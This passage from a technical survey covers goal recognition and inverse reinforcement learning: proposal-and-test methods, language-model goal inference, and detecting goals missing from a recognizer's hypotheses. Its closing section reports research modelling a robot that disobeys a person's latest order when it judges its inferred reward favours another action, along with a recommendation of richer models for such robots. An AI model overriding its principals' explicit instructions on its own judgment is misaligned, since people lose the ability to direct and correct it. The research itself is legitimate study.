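P(O | f) = λ W(f) S(f) + (1 − λ) / (1 + m)

Here m is the number of facts that exclude f. If f has come closer or stayed true, W(f) is 1 divided by the number of facts in its group that have done so, and otherwise it is 0. S(f) lowers the likelihood of facts that keep switching between true and false. The last term keeps the likelihood above zero, so one step in the wrong direction can't rule out a fact.

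In the published example, a passenger has four possible goals, being in one of three cities or on a plane, and each has a prior probability of 0.25. The published numbers are consistent with λ = 0.8. With that value, an action that brings the passenger closer to every goal except city 3 has a likelihood of 0.8/3 + 0.05 = 0.32 for each of those three goals and 0.05 for city 3. The posteriors have the same values. After a second such action and then one that brings the passenger closer only to city 1, the probability of city 1 is 0.89.

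Halfway through a plan, the new version had an average precision of 0.33 and an average recall of 0.68 across Driverlog, Rovers and Zenotravel. AUTOGRAPH averaged 0.60 and 0.32 in the same domains, so the new version found about twice as many of the goal's facts but also guessed many more wrong ones. In Rovers, the new version's precision stayed at 0.28 and its recall at 1.00 from before the first action until three quarters of the way through the plan.

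*A New Heuristic-Based Model of Goal Recognition Without Libraries* (Pattison, 2015) develops this approach into a general model and a recognizer called IGRAPH. The model does not assume, as AUTOGRAPH's original formal model did, that the actor always takes the shortest route. It also estimates how many actions remain, predicts the states the actor will pass through, and can detect that the actor has given up a goal. Pattison explains that an open goal space is difficult because, if the current state contains k facts, the actor may have wanted any of 2ᵏ − 1 combinations of them, and a single action may add several facts that the actor didn't care about. IGRAPH uses a simplified model because computing exact distances to every possible goal is intractable.

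### Does the domain model already contain every goal?

A domain model contains candidate goals as combinations of its facts, but someone has to choose those facts and can leave some out. Pattison comes close to arguing that a domain model makes goal lists unnecessary when he writes that his model needs "no prior assumptions of the domain, plans or agent being observed". He gives the example of a parent who drives to a supermarket, a factory and a school, and then goes home with a child. He points out that a recognizer with a plan library can't explain the trip if the library's designer forgot about visits to the school. The same is true of a domain model that doesn't include the school.

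The choice of facts can also show which goals the modeler expected. A fact that no action requires matters to a plan only if it is part of the goal, so the modeler probably included it as a possible goal. Rovers was the only one of Pattison and Long's test domains with facts that actions can add but never require or delete, and it was also the domain where AUTOGRAPH did best. AUTOGRAPH may have done well there partly because it recovered a list of goals that the modeler had built into the domain.

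The form of the goals is another limit, because goals such as delivering one parcel before another still require extra facts about what the actor has done.

Still, choosing the facts restricts the recognizer much less than listing the goals by hand. If a café opens at (4,2), the grid model already contains that cell, whereas a list of three destinations doesn't. The modeler only has to anticipate the facts that make up a goal, and the recognizer can combine them in ways nobody thought of. So the argument that the model contains every goal is wrong as stated, but deriving goals from the model avoids many of the omissions in a handwritten list.

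However, adding facts to the model can reduce the number of goals the recognizer can discard. Lesh and Etzioni's recognizer discards the goal of finding a printer when the user opens the "papers" directory, but only because its model leaves out the possibility that a file there lists the printers. They point out that in a complete model, most actions could contribute to most goals. The recognizer could then discard very few goals and would need another way to judge which are plausible, such as statistics about past behavior or a language model.

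## Proposing candidate goals while the behavior unfolds

A recognizer can also wait until the actor does something before generating candidate goals. A *proposer* then generates a few goals that fit what the actor has just done. *Inverse planning* tests them by working out how an actor with each goal would have behaved, and the recognizer drops the goals that would make the observed behavior irrational. AUTOGRAPH also builds its goals while the actor is acting, but it evaluates each fact separately instead of testing complete goals.

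Proposing a goal takes much less computation than testing one, so the two steps work well together. When a friend gets up and walks to the kitchen, it's easy to guess that they want a snack or some tea. Testing either guess requires simulating how someone with that goal would plan.

### A particle filter for words

*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) presents a recognizer of this kind, called *open-ended SIPS*. It extends Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), the 2020 method that models an actor with a limited planning budget. Open-ended SIPS generates its own candidate goals, whereas SIPS needs a list of them. It is tested in Block Words, where Ramírez and Geffner's recognizer had about 20 words to choose from. In the new test, the goal can be any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks can spell, reading down the tower.

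Open-ended SIPS is a *particle filter*. It keeps a small collection of guesses, called particles, each with a weight that represents how probable it is. After every action by the actor, it does the following:

1. The proposer generates N new goals from the current towers and the latest action.
2. For each new goal, the filter simulates how an actor with that goal would have planned from the start, and computes a weight.
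3. For each goal it already had, the filter multiplies the weight by the probability of the latest action under that goal.
4. The filter draws N particles from the whole collection, with heavier ones more likely to survive, and merges duplicates.

The action probabilities come from the Boltzmann formula, with costs estimated by a limited search. The filter scores each new goal by how well it explains all the actions so far, as it does for earlier goals.

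The proposer is an *n-gram model*, which records how often short runs of letters occur together in English words. It usually proposes words that would complete the tower the actor has just added to. If that tower doesn't look like part of a word, the actor may have moved a block to get at one underneath, so the model proposes words that use the uncovered block instead. Drawing a word takes about the same time however many words there are.

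Suppose the actor puts "i" on top of a tower that reads "nk", and the proposer completes "ink" to "pink". The actor then picks up "t" and puts it on the "p" block. The tower still reads "ink", so a proposer on its own would keep suggesting "pink". But an actor who wanted "pink" would have no reason to cover the "p". Each of the two moves adds two steps to the shortest plan for "pink". With β = 1, the value the researchers used, each move is about 7 times less likely than the best one. The weight of "pink" therefore falls by a factor of about 55 relative to a word for which both moves were the best, and "pink" will probably not be selected in the next draw.

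The weight of a newly proposed goal g is

weight(g) = P(g, plans, states, actions) / Q(g | latest state, latest action)

The numerator combines the prior probability of g with how well the simulated plans explain the observed actions. The denominator Q is the probability that the proposer would suggest g. Dividing by Q keeps a goal from seeming more probable just because the proposer suggests it often. Suppose "pink" and "sink" have equal priors and explain the actions equally well, but the proposer suggests "pink" three times as often. Each "pink" particle then gets a third of the weight of a "sink" particle, so on average the two words have equal total weight.

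### The Block Words experiment

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the filter's guesses with those of 100 people in the United States. Each person watched 8 of 16 animated scenarios, which paused several times so that the viewer could type in guesses or remove earlier ones. There were four kinds of scenario. In the first, completing the latest tower was enough to find the word. In the second, some completions were irrational, as in the "pink" example. In the third, the first few moves suggested a misleading word. The fourth had uncommon goals, such as "chump" and "wizard".

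The study compared the filter with two other methods. *Exact inference* applied the same model of the actor to every word the blocks could spell (145 to 807 words, depending on the scenario). *Guessing only* used the proposer without inverse planning. Similarity is the overlap between a method's probabilities and people's guesses divided by their union, so identical distributions score 1. Accuracy is the average probability a method gave to the true word. The ranges cover collections of 2 to 50 particles.

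| Method | Similarity to people | Accuracy | Seconds per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact inference | 0.31 | 0.15 | 7.3 |
| Open-ended SIPS | 0.33–0.36 | 0.17–0.18 | 0.08–0.95 |
| Guessing only | 0.30–0.32 | 0.14–0.15 | under 0.01 |

The filter is much faster than exact inference but only slightly more similar to the human responses. Two halves of the human group had a similarity of only 0.44 to each other, which limits how well any model could do. The researchers tuned the filter's proposer and number of particles to fit the human responses, while exact inference has no such settings. They excluded 175 of the 800 responses because the participants never updated their guesses or never removed any. This may favor the filter, since it predicts that people will remove guesses.

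The scenarios with irrational completions give better evidence for inverse planning. In one of them, the actor puts "m" on top of "f", which makes "make" and "fake" less likely than "take". People and both inverse-planning methods ranked the words this way, but the guessing-only method did not. In these scenarios, people and open-ended SIPS were both considerably more accurate than the guessing-only method.

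One likely reason the approximation was more accurate than exact inference is that the filter concentrates its probability on words that complete a visible tower, while exact inference spreads it over hundreds of words. This concentration raises measured accuracy if the favored words are often right. With only two particles, the probability of the true word varied widely from run to run, with a standard deviation of 0.22, compared with 0.05 for 50 particles.

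Inverse planning can partly make up for a poor proposer. One proposer completes a randomly chosen tower, although it is still more likely to choose towers that look like words. Its accuracy was about 0.07 on its own and between 0.12 and 0.16 with inverse planning.

### How open is a dictionary?

The goals in the experiment were a closed set of up to 807 dictionary words, all of which exact inference could list. Only the filter's working list was open, because words entered and left it as the actor moved.

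An actor in the same room might be spelling a surname or a word in Welsh, or sorting the blocks by color. None of these goals is in the dictionary, so their prior probability is zero. Adding particles wouldn't help, because it only brings the filter closer to the exact posterior over dictionary words. The proposer also has to cover every word in the dictionary. If Q is zero for a word, the filter will never test that word, even if it has a high prior and explains the behavior perfectly.

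The method needs a prior, a proposer and a way to simulate planning. All three can exist for an infinite set of goals, so the method doesn't depend on a dictionary. The paper suggests that language models could supply statistics about which subgoals go together in other domains. Block Words shows that propose-and-test can search a large set quickly, but it doesn't test the method on a set that nobody can write down.

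### Splitting a demonstration into subgoals

IRL can also infer the number of goals from the data instead of fixing it in advance. Michini and How (2012), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divide the demonstrations into parts and explain each part with its own simple reward function. As *Can Co-robots Learn to Teach?* (2016) describes it, each reward is positive at a single point and zero everywhere else. Each reward therefore amounts to a destination, or *subgoal*, much like a goal in goal recognition.

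The prior over ways to divide the observed steps among subgoals is a *Chinese restaurant process*. Each step joins an existing subgoal with a probability proportional to the number of steps already assigned to it, or starts a new subgoal with a probability proportional to a constant α. If one subgoal has four steps, another has two, and α = 1, the next step has a prior probability of 4/7 of joining the first, 2/7 of joining the second and 1/7 of starting a new one. The method combines these probabilities with how well each subgoal explains the action, so it adds a subgoal only when the existing ones explain the behavior badly.

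The actor in an earlier section set out for A at (4,0), changed its mind at (2,0), and walked four cells north and two cells west to B at (0,4). B alone doesn't explain the two moves east. Adding A as a subgoal explains them, and the other six moves follow a shortest route to B. But a subgoal at (2,4) fits equally well, since the first six moves lead to (2,4) and the last two lead from there to B.

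One way to keep the search manageable is to limit subgoals to states that the actor visited. In this example, the method could propose (2,0) or (2,4) but not A, because the actor never reached it. This restriction does little harm when the demonstrations are complete, but it would be a serious problem for a goal recognizer, which usually has to name a destination before the actor arrives.

Michini and How report results comparable to those of other IRL methods on simple examples. Their method can also handle cyclic tasks, in which the actor ends where it began. A reward at the starting cell alone would give the actor no reason to leave, but two subgoals, one at another cell and one at the start, can explain a trip there and back. Michini and How consider the method efficient when there are many states and few demonstrations. Arora and Doshi add that calculating the likelihood still takes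 a lot of computation when the state space is large and the demonstrations are long.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling* (2018) points out that the model ignores the order of the steps. Shuffling them wouldn't change its conclusions, so it can find that an actor had two subgoals without representing when the actor switched between them. Its subgoals must also be destinations. If an actor paces between (0,0) and (1,0) because it dislikes the upper rows, the model can propose a subgoal at each end, but not the dislike. Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, avoid this limit by applying a similar prior to whole reward functions, which makes the search space much larger.

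### Goals from conversation

N-grams capture little beyond spelling. A language model is trained on text about cooking, cleaning, shopping and much more, so it can propose goals in domains where nobody has collected statistics. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model this way in GOOD (GOals from Open-ended Dialogue), which infers goals from what a user tells an assistant, not from the user's actions.

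Its hypotheses are sets of goals in plain English. A user may begin with "buy cake ingredients", narrow this down to "vanilla cake for 12", and add "no dairy" after the assistant asks a question. After each round of conversation, a language model revises the existing sets, proposes new ones and removes the least likely. The model may include goals that the user has implied but not stated, and it removes goals once the assistant has achieved them.

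An earlier version, *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2024), applied Bayes' rule to the proposed goals, which requires the probability of the conversation under each one. The later version can instead ask the language model which of two goal sets is more likely given the conversation, and repeat this for other pairs. The more likely set gets two win points and the other gets two loss points. If the model rates both sets as likely, each gets one win point, and if it rates both as unlikely, each gets one loss point. A set that wins once, loses once and is once rated likely along with its rival has three win points and two loss points, so its estimated win rate is 0.6. GOOD acts on the sets whose estimated win rate is high enough and certain enough.

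A win rate is easier to get from a language model than a probability, but it depends on which other sets are in the pool. Adding several weak sets raises the win rate of a mediocre one, even if the user has said nothing new. Ma and colleagues don't claim that the procedure converges on the right answer. They tested it on grocery shopping, household robotics and coding, using simulated users and a language model as the judge, with some human checks. They report that the procedure served users' preferences better than assistants that didn't keep track of goals.

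### Combining words and actions

In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) describe BALI (Bidirectional Action-Language Inference), a system that a kitchen robot can use to infer a person's goal from what they say and do. For example, the person might make a vague request, such as "I want a sweet, healthy breakfast", and start to fetch oats and fruit. A language model proposes possible dishes based on the request, the actions and a running summary. A language model also scores how well each dish fits. BALI then looks a few steps ahead and picks an action that would help with the most likely dishes.

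BALI can also ask a question when it is uncertain. It measures uncertainty by the entropy of its beliefs, −Σ p(g) log p(g), and asks when

entropy > interruption cost × log(number of goals)

Entropy can't exceed the logarithm of the number of goals, so the rule compares the penalty for asking a question with the robot's uncertainty as a fraction of that maximum. The penalty is highest right after a question and then falls, which keeps the robot from asking too often. The robot prefers questions whose answers would divide the likely goals, such as "Warm or chilled?" when the person might be making either oatmeal or a parfait.

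The researchers ran 967 simulated sessions in which a person cooked one of 30 recipes, taking 23 steps on average. In the open condition, the robot didn't have the list of recipes. The table shows the share of time steps at which each method named the right dish, and the number of unnecessary steps the robot took per session.

| Method, without a list of recipes | Right dish first | Right dish in top three | Unnecessary steps |
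|---|---|---|---|
| Small language model alone | 56.4% | 87.3% | 13.1 |
| Actions only | 49.8% | 87.3% | 11.8 |
| GOOD | 56.7% | 89.8% | 13.4 |
| BALI without questions | 57.5% | 98.1% | 4.9 |
| BALI with questions, small model | 75.2% | 98.8% | 4.1 |
| BALI with questions, large model | 78.9% | 98.9% | 3.1 |

When it asked no questions, BALI ranked the right dish first only slightly more often than GOOD did. It was better at keeping the right dish in its top three and at avoiding useless steps. Most of its improvement in ranking the right dish first came from asking roughly two questions per session. These abilities are useful for a kitchen robot, but they aren't evidence that BALI interprets actions better than competing systems.

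Some results are also hard to reconcile. When the robot had the list of 30 recipes, BALI with questions and the small model ranked the right dish first only 64.0% of the time, less often than without the list. Knowing the possible answers shouldn't make the right one harder to find, so looser matches may have been counted as correct when there was no list. Ghose and colleagues also report that, with questions but no list, the last wrong guess came on average 6% to 7% of the way through a session. The right dish should then have ranked first more than 90% of the time, but the reported figures are 75% to 79%.

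The condition was open only from the robot's side, because every true goal was one of 30 recipes for pasta, stew, salad, oatmeal, smoothies or parfaits, all of which appear many times in a language model's training data. People in real kitchens also have other goals, such as clearing out leftovers or hiding a birthday cake. The researchers ran three trials with a real robot and people from their own group, which were enough to show that the system can work but not how often it does.

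### Can a language model judge the candidates?

BALI uses language models both to propose goals and to score them. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* tests only the scoring. Its language models receive the domain model, the initial state, a list of candidate goals and some of the actor's actions, and must score each goal. They can't add goals, but the true goal is always on the list, so none of their mistakes can come from failing to propose it.

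The study compared four language models with a recognizer based on landmarks, which here are actions that every plan for a goal must contain. The recognizer ranks each goal by the share of its landmarks that the actor has completed. The problems came from four planning domains and averaged about 14 candidate goals each. Accuracy is the share of problems in which the true goal was among the top-ranked goals. Precision gives less credit when several goals tie for the top.

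| Recognizer | Accuracy, 10% of actions | Accuracy, 50% | Accuracy, 100% | Precision, 10% | Precision, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 45% | 69% | 99% | 39% | 89% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67% | 77% | 97% | 28% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 45% | 79% | 15% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 36% | 45% | 16% | 32% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3% | 7% | 25% | 3% | 24% |

GPT-OSS-20B seems to outperform the landmark recognizer when few actions are visible, but it did so by returning an average of 4.9 goals per problem, compared with 1.3 for the landmark recognizer. GPT-4o hardly improved between seeing a tenth of the plan and seeing all of it. Its explanations often contradicted its scores. In one case, it wrote that no goal mentioned a certain block when several did. Qwen often returned no answer.

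A judge like GPT-4o would be a poor replacement for inverse planning, because it would keep preferring whatever goal seemed plausible at the start. But not all language models have this flaw, since GPT-OSS-20B did about as well as landmark-based recognition once it had the full plan. The test may also underrate the models, because the prompt asked for the scores before the explanation and didn't mention that actions could be missing from the sequence. Some models noticed that an action was impossible without an earlier, unseen one and concluded that the sequence was invalid.

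### Keeping proposals and tests separate

Other systems use a language model to propose goals but test them with a separate calculation. In one example from *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), Carol wants to book a restaurant for Alice's surprise party without asking what Alice likes. A language model lists 20 hypotheses about Alice's tastes, and inverse planning updates their probabilities as Carol sees what Alice does. The system eventually gave the highest probability to Alice's true preferences, while a language model without inverse planning did not.

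*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies the particle filter to a robot arm that a person steers with a joystick. A language model proposes goals from a description of the scene and a list of the goals the person has already completed or rejected. For example, once the arm holds a sponge, the model may propose cleaning the plate. The filter then raises the weight of the goals whose motions match the joystick input. With a fixed list of candidate goals, this becomes the standard method for such robots. In a study with 12 people, the paper's method reduced the time they spent steering.

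*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (RIR) has the most expressive goals of these systems, because it writes them as short Python programs. It learns from one to three complete demonstrations, so it doesn't yet work while the actor is still acting. Given a scene, a program combines facts to achieve, subgoals to achieve in order, and constraints to respect into instructions for a planner. For example, one program specifies that all the utensils go in a pot, upright and in order of size. It applies to any set of utensils, whereas a STRIPS goal would have to name each one.

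A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, looks at the demonstrations and proposes several programs. A planner scores them, and the model receives the scores and a list of what went wrong before it proposes improved versions. The score depends on three things:

- The demonstration has to satisfy the program. A program that requires upright utensils fails if one of them is lying down.
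- The demonstrated strategy has to be sensible compared with other strategies that the planner finds. A detour is evidence of a subgoal only if a more direct plan would otherwise have been better.
- The program should be specific. "Put the mug down" fits almost any demonstration with a mug, so it explains very little.

RIR measures specificity by sampling ways to carry out a weaker program and counting how many also satisfy a stricter one, giving low-cost samples more weight. Suppose a fifth of the low-cost ways to put down a mug leave it on the coaster, and a tenth of those keep it upright throughout. If the person only wanted to put the mug down, a demonstration would do both by chance with a probability of 1 in 50, so the stricter program gains a factor of 50 over the weaker one.

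The table compares RIR with a version that lacks the planner's scores. People demonstrated tasks in a simulated world, such as moving the largest triangle to one corner and the others to another. The table shows how often the inferred program did the right thing in new scenes, with standard errors.

| Tasks | Demonstrations | RIR | Without the planner's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 1 | 30.4% ± 2.5 | 18.7% ± 2.2 |
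| Spatial | 3 | 58.9% ± 4.4 | 22.4% ± 2.9 |
| With conditions or counting | 3 | 24.0% ± 4.3 | 14.5% ± 4.0 |

The scores helped most on spatial tasks with three demonstrations. The difference in the last row could be due to chance. RIR also inferred the right program for three of four tasks with a real robot arm, and its plans succeeded in 42% of new scenes after one demonstration and 57% after three. Without the planner's scores, its plans succeeded in 10% after three. According to the paper, RIR matches people when it is allowed five answers, but the people in that comparison gave only one.

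RIR has no equivalent of dividing by Q, because the probability that the vision-language model would generate a given program is unknown. The RIR paper acknowledges that the method only ranks a finite pool of programs and isn't a true particle filter. A wrong program can therefore rank first if the right one isn't in the pool.

### Missed goals and rejected goals

Each method has goals that it can't propose, however long it watches:

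| Method | Where its goals come from | What it can't propose |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended SIPS | Completions of partial words | Anything outside its dictionary |
| Michini and How's IRL | Single points in the state or feature space | Avoidance and trade-offs |
| GOOD | A language model and a conversation | Goals that the model can't put into words |
| BALI | A language model, a request and actions | Goals that the model can't put into words |
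| RIR | Programs for a planner | Goals that the planner's instructions can't express |
| Ranking by a language model | A list that someone supplies | Anything not on the list |

In the version tested, RIR's planner could only pick up, move and place objects, so it couldn't represent the goal of watering a plant, even if the vision-language model recognized the watering can. GOOD and BALI have no such fixed boundary, but in practice they are limited by what a language model tends to suggest, which is harder to determine than the contents of a fixed list.

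A method that is able to propose a goal may also propose it too late. In one Block Words scenario, the true word was "chump", and the researchers had chosen moves that made "jump" and "hump" seem likely. By step 10, the moves were enough for exact inference to give "chump" a noticeable probability. Most people didn't think of it until step 12, the last step, and open-ended SIPS with two particles didn't propose it until then either.

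The output doesn't distinguish a goal that the actor's behavior has made unlikely, such as "pink" after the actor buries the "p", from a goal that is missing because the proposer didn't suggest it, such as "chump" at step 10. A separate test is needed to detect that none of the remaining goals fits. A particle filter can also drop a good goal by chance. If a goal has 30% of the weight and the filter draws two particles independently, there is a 49% chance that it draws neither from that goal. The proposer may suggest the goal again after the next action.

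When the method infers the wrong goal, a researcher who knows the true one can diagnose the error by adding it to the pool by hand and rerunning the test. If the true goal now ranks first, the proposer had failed to generate it, and more particles or a better proposer would help. If another goal still ranks higher, more proposals won't help, because the error lies in the prior or the model of the actor, or the actor behaved as if it wanted something else.

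## Goals that are not among the hypotheses

If the true goal is not on a recognizer's list, the recognizer still returns an answer, often with high confidence. Outside an experiment, nobody knows the true goal, so nobody can add it to the list and rerun the test.

### Two walks to unlisted places

Suppose the grid continues beyond its old edges, so the actor always has four possible moves. The candidate goals are still A, B and C, but the actor may instead be heading for X at (2,−3) or Y at (2,3).

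```
 4   B  .  .  .  C
 3   .  .  Y  .  .
 2   .  .  .  .  .
 1   .  .  .  .  .
 0   S  .  .  .  A
-1   .  .  .  .  .
-2   .  .  .  .  .
-3   .  .  X  .  .
     0  1  2  3  4
```

The actor first walks two cells east and three south, to X. The recognizer multiplies the probabilities of these actions, with β = 1 and equal priors. An actor heading for A would take each step east with probability 0.71, the first step south with probability 0.10, and the other two with probability 0.06 each. The product is 0.00017, so an actor heading for A would be very unlikely to take this path, but one heading for B or C would be even less likely to. Bayes' rule divides each likelihood by the sum of all three, which gives A a posterior of 0.80.

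An actor that picked every move at random would take these five steps with probability 1/4⁵, or 0.00098, which is more than five times the likelihood under A. If the recognizer includes this random mover as a fourth hypothesis, "none of these", with the same prior as the others, that hypothesis gets a posterior probability of 0.82.

Now the actor walks two cells east and three north, to Y. All five steps are also good moves for an actor heading for C, so C gets 0.91 and "none" gets only 0.05.

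| Hypothesis | Walk to X: likelihood | Posterior without "none" | Posterior with "none" | Walk to Y: likelihood | Posterior without "none" | Posterior with "none" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00017 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.00017 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.000001 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00049 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| C | 0.00004 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.01657 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| None of these | 0.00098 | – | 0.82 | 0.00098 | – | 0.05 |

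A missing goal is *detectable* if the behavior fits every listed goal badly, as in the walk to X. It is *masked* if some listed goal explains the behavior well, as C explains the walk to Y. Whether a missing goal is detectable or masked depends on the goal, the starting cell and the listed goals. On the original 5-by-5 grid, every cell lies on some shortest route from (0,0) to C, so C would mask any unlisted goal that the agent walked to efficiently.

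Even when an unlisted goal is detectable, the posterior alone can't reveal it. After the first step east, A has a posterior of only 0.57, because that step also fits C well. A rule that rejects any answer with a posterior below 0.7 would therefore reject A when the recognizer is merely undecided between two listed goals, but accept A when the actor is standing on the unlisted goal X.

Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, found the same problem with a simulated robot arm that a person steers with the robot's help. They moved the arm along the best path to a goal the robot didn't know. The posterior probability of one known goal quickly rose to 1. If the robot had shared control according to this posterior, the person would have had no control left.

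### Thresholds and null hypotheses

Image recognition has a similar problem, because a classifier trained on 1,000 kinds of object will eventually be given an image of another kind. *Open-set recognition* lets the classifier label such an image "unknown". In the simplest version, which Bendale and Boult (2014) describe in *Towards Open World Recognition*, the classifier assigns the highest-scoring class only if its score is above a threshold.

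The score has to fall as the input moves away from known examples. Bendale and Boult prove that a threshold on such a score can limit how much of the input space far from those examples the classifier assigns to known classes. They warn that this doesn't work for every score, and that the normalized probabilities in common classifiers don't account for unfamiliar inputs. The posterior of A doesn't account for them either.

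A goal recognizer should therefore apply its threshold to the likelihood before normalizing, and allow for the length of the walk, since every step multiplies the likelihood by a number below 1. Ten good steps towards a distant goal in the northeast would have a likelihood of about 0.0003, not much higher than A's likelihood for the walk to X. The geometric mean per step is more useful. It is 0.18 for A on the walk to X and 0.44 for C on the walk to Y, compared with 0.25 for random moves.

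A null hypothesis such as the random mover works much like a threshold at 0.25, but it also yields a probability for "none". That probability depends heavily on the prior. If the recognizer gives "none" a prior of 1% instead of 25%, its posterior at X is only 0.12. Two more steps south would raise it to 0.71.

Neither method detects the walk to Y. One could replace the random mover with a null hypothesis that the actor is walking efficiently to some unlisted place. This would explain the walk to Y well, but it would explain most walks to C just as well, so the recognizer would need a good prior to tell them apart.

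### Using β to measure the fit

β normally describes the actor, with a low value for someone who makes many mistakes. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, proposed reading it as a measure of how well the model fits. If a person walks straight to a destination the robot doesn't know, their steps look irrational under every known destination, and the estimated β falls.

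The recognizer can estimate β separately for each goal by finding the value that makes the observed moves most likely. For the walk to X, the estimate is about 0.1 for A and 0 for B and C. An actor with a β of 0 moves at random, so none of the three goals explains the walk much better than random movement does. For the walk to Y, the estimate for C has no upper limit, because the actor never made a bad move.

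Zurek and colleagues use a formula for continuous movement that also needs only the costs:

β̂ = t k / (2 (λ + extra cost))

Here t is the number of time steps, k is the number of dimensions of the action, and λ comes from a prior that keeps the estimate finite. The extra cost is the cost of the path so far, plus the lowest cost of reaching the goal from there, minus the lowest cost of reaching it from the start. If β̂ is below some threshold for every known goal, the robot concludes that the person's goal is missing from its list. Until then, the person keeps a share min(1, 1/β̂) of the control, where β̂ is the value for the most likely goal.

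The formula gives only a rough idea of the consequences, because the grid isn't continuous. With k = 2 and λ = 1, β̂ for the walk to X is 0.71 for A and C and 0.45 for B, so the person keeps full control. For the walk to Y, β̂ is 5 for C, so the person keeps only 20% of the control and the robot uses the rest to steer towards C. The safeguard therefore makes the robot help with the wrong task when the person's goal is masked.

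In the simulated arm tests, β̂ stayed low for every known goal, as intended, when the person headed for an unknown goal or tried to pour from a cup, a skill the robot didn't have. The person kept full control in both cases. An older method that shared control according to distance wrongly identified a known goal near the person's path as the true one, so the person had to work against the robot.

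### When the reward lacks a feature

The corresponding problem in IRL arises when the reward function omits a feature the person cares about. The observer can infer a weight for every feature it has and still be unable to represent what the person wants.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, extended the β estimate to this case. Their method computes a joint posterior over the feature weights θ and β:

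P(θ, β | demonstration) ∝ P(demonstration | θ, β) P(θ, β)

β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the weights, so they compare only weight vectors of length 1. If the probability is concentrated on low values of β for every weight vector, none of the available rewards explains the demonstration.

In a test of this, 12 people guided a real robot arm carrying a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's reward had three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. There were 19 possible weight vectors and nine values of β, from 0.01 to 100.

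| What people tried to do | Could the reward express it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | 10 of 12 demonstrations gave a high β to the right weights |
| Keep the cup away from their body | No | β was low for all weights |
| The same, from another starting position | No | Some demonstrations gave a high β to avoiding the laptop |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | One demonstration could be unclear, but all 12 together gave the right weights |

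The two middle rows show a detectable and a masked version of the same aim. From the new starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, so avoiding the laptop explained them well even though it was not the aim. Other people took a path close to the laptop, and their demonstrations gave a low β. With all 12 demonstrations combined, β was low overall, but avoiding the laptop still fitted slightly better than the alternatives.

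The last row shows the opposite error. The table feature adds up the cup's distance from the table over the whole movement, so the best path drops almost immediately and then runs along the tabletop. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which looked like a poor attempt to minimize that total. A single demonstration could therefore raise a false alarm even though the right feature was on the list.

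### Learning less from a correction

Bobu and colleagues also studied people who push the robot while it is working. Suppose the robot's reward includes the distance from the table but not the angle of the cup. Someone who pushes the arm to turn the cup upright may also move it up or down a little, and a standard learner treats this as a sign that the person wants a different height.

To avoid this, their method compares the push with the smallest push that would have had the same effect on the known features. A push straight down is an efficient way to lower the cup, so it gives a high β. A push mostly sideways that lowers the cup slightly gives a low β. The method converts β into a probability p that the known features explain the push, and then updates the weights:

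new θ = old θ − α p (change in features)

Here α is the step size. When p is 1, this is the standard update, and when p is 0, the robot learns nothing from the push.

To find out which values of β to expect, the researchers asked another 12 people to correct a specific aspect of the movement. β was significantly higher when the robot's features covered that aspect (p = 0.0017). The researchers also used these pushes to fit the conversion from β to a probability. A robot in someone's home would need similar labeled data, and Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet automate this calibration.

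In the user study, 12 people corrected the cup's height or angle in four tasks, two with the relevant feature in the robot's reward and two without it. The researchers measured error as how far the features of the robot's movement were from those of the ideal movement. When the feature was missing, the new method had a significantly lower error than the standard update (p = 0.001). When the feature was present, the two methods did not differ significantly (p = 0.9991). Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method (p = 0.0046), but their ratings of whether the robot did the task as they wanted did not differ significantly (p = 0.35).

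That last result makes sense because the robot didn't learn about the cup's angle with either method. It only avoided drawing wrong conclusions about the height.

### Misfit that passes for noise

Bobu and colleagues say that perhaps the biggest limitation of their method is that a robot can mistake a missing hypothesis for slight noise in what the person does. The laptop demonstrations are one example. They expect this to happen more often as the range of possible rewards grows, since some reward will then fit almost any single demonstration. They propose using more varied data, because a wrong explanation that fits one demonstration is less likely to fit them all.

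A low β can mean that the list of rewards is wrong or that the Boltzmann model of the actor is, and the paper acknowledges that its method can't determine which. On the grid, the actor that ended up at X may have wanted an unlisted place, or it may have wanted A and taken a long detour because it falsely believed that the direct route was blocked. β for A is about 0.1 in both cases, but the list is incomplete only in the first.

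Skalse and Abate derive exact conditions for how far an actor's policy can depart from each standard model before the inferred reward is wrong. These conditions help to judge how robust an IRL method is, but they are hard to check from the actor's behavior without knowing its reward.

### Does a richer reward function help?

An obvious response is to give the observer more features, and *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) provides some evidence for this. It models a robot that infers an imperfect person's reward from their orders, then does whatever is best under that reward, even if that contradicts the latest order. Such a robot can do better than one that always obeys, as long as its model is right.

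If the robot's reward lacks features that matter to the person, it disobeys more often than it should, and the person may be better off with a robot that always obeys. If the reward has extra, irrelevant features, the robot obeys more often and still does better than one that always obeys. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend a more complex model when in doubt.

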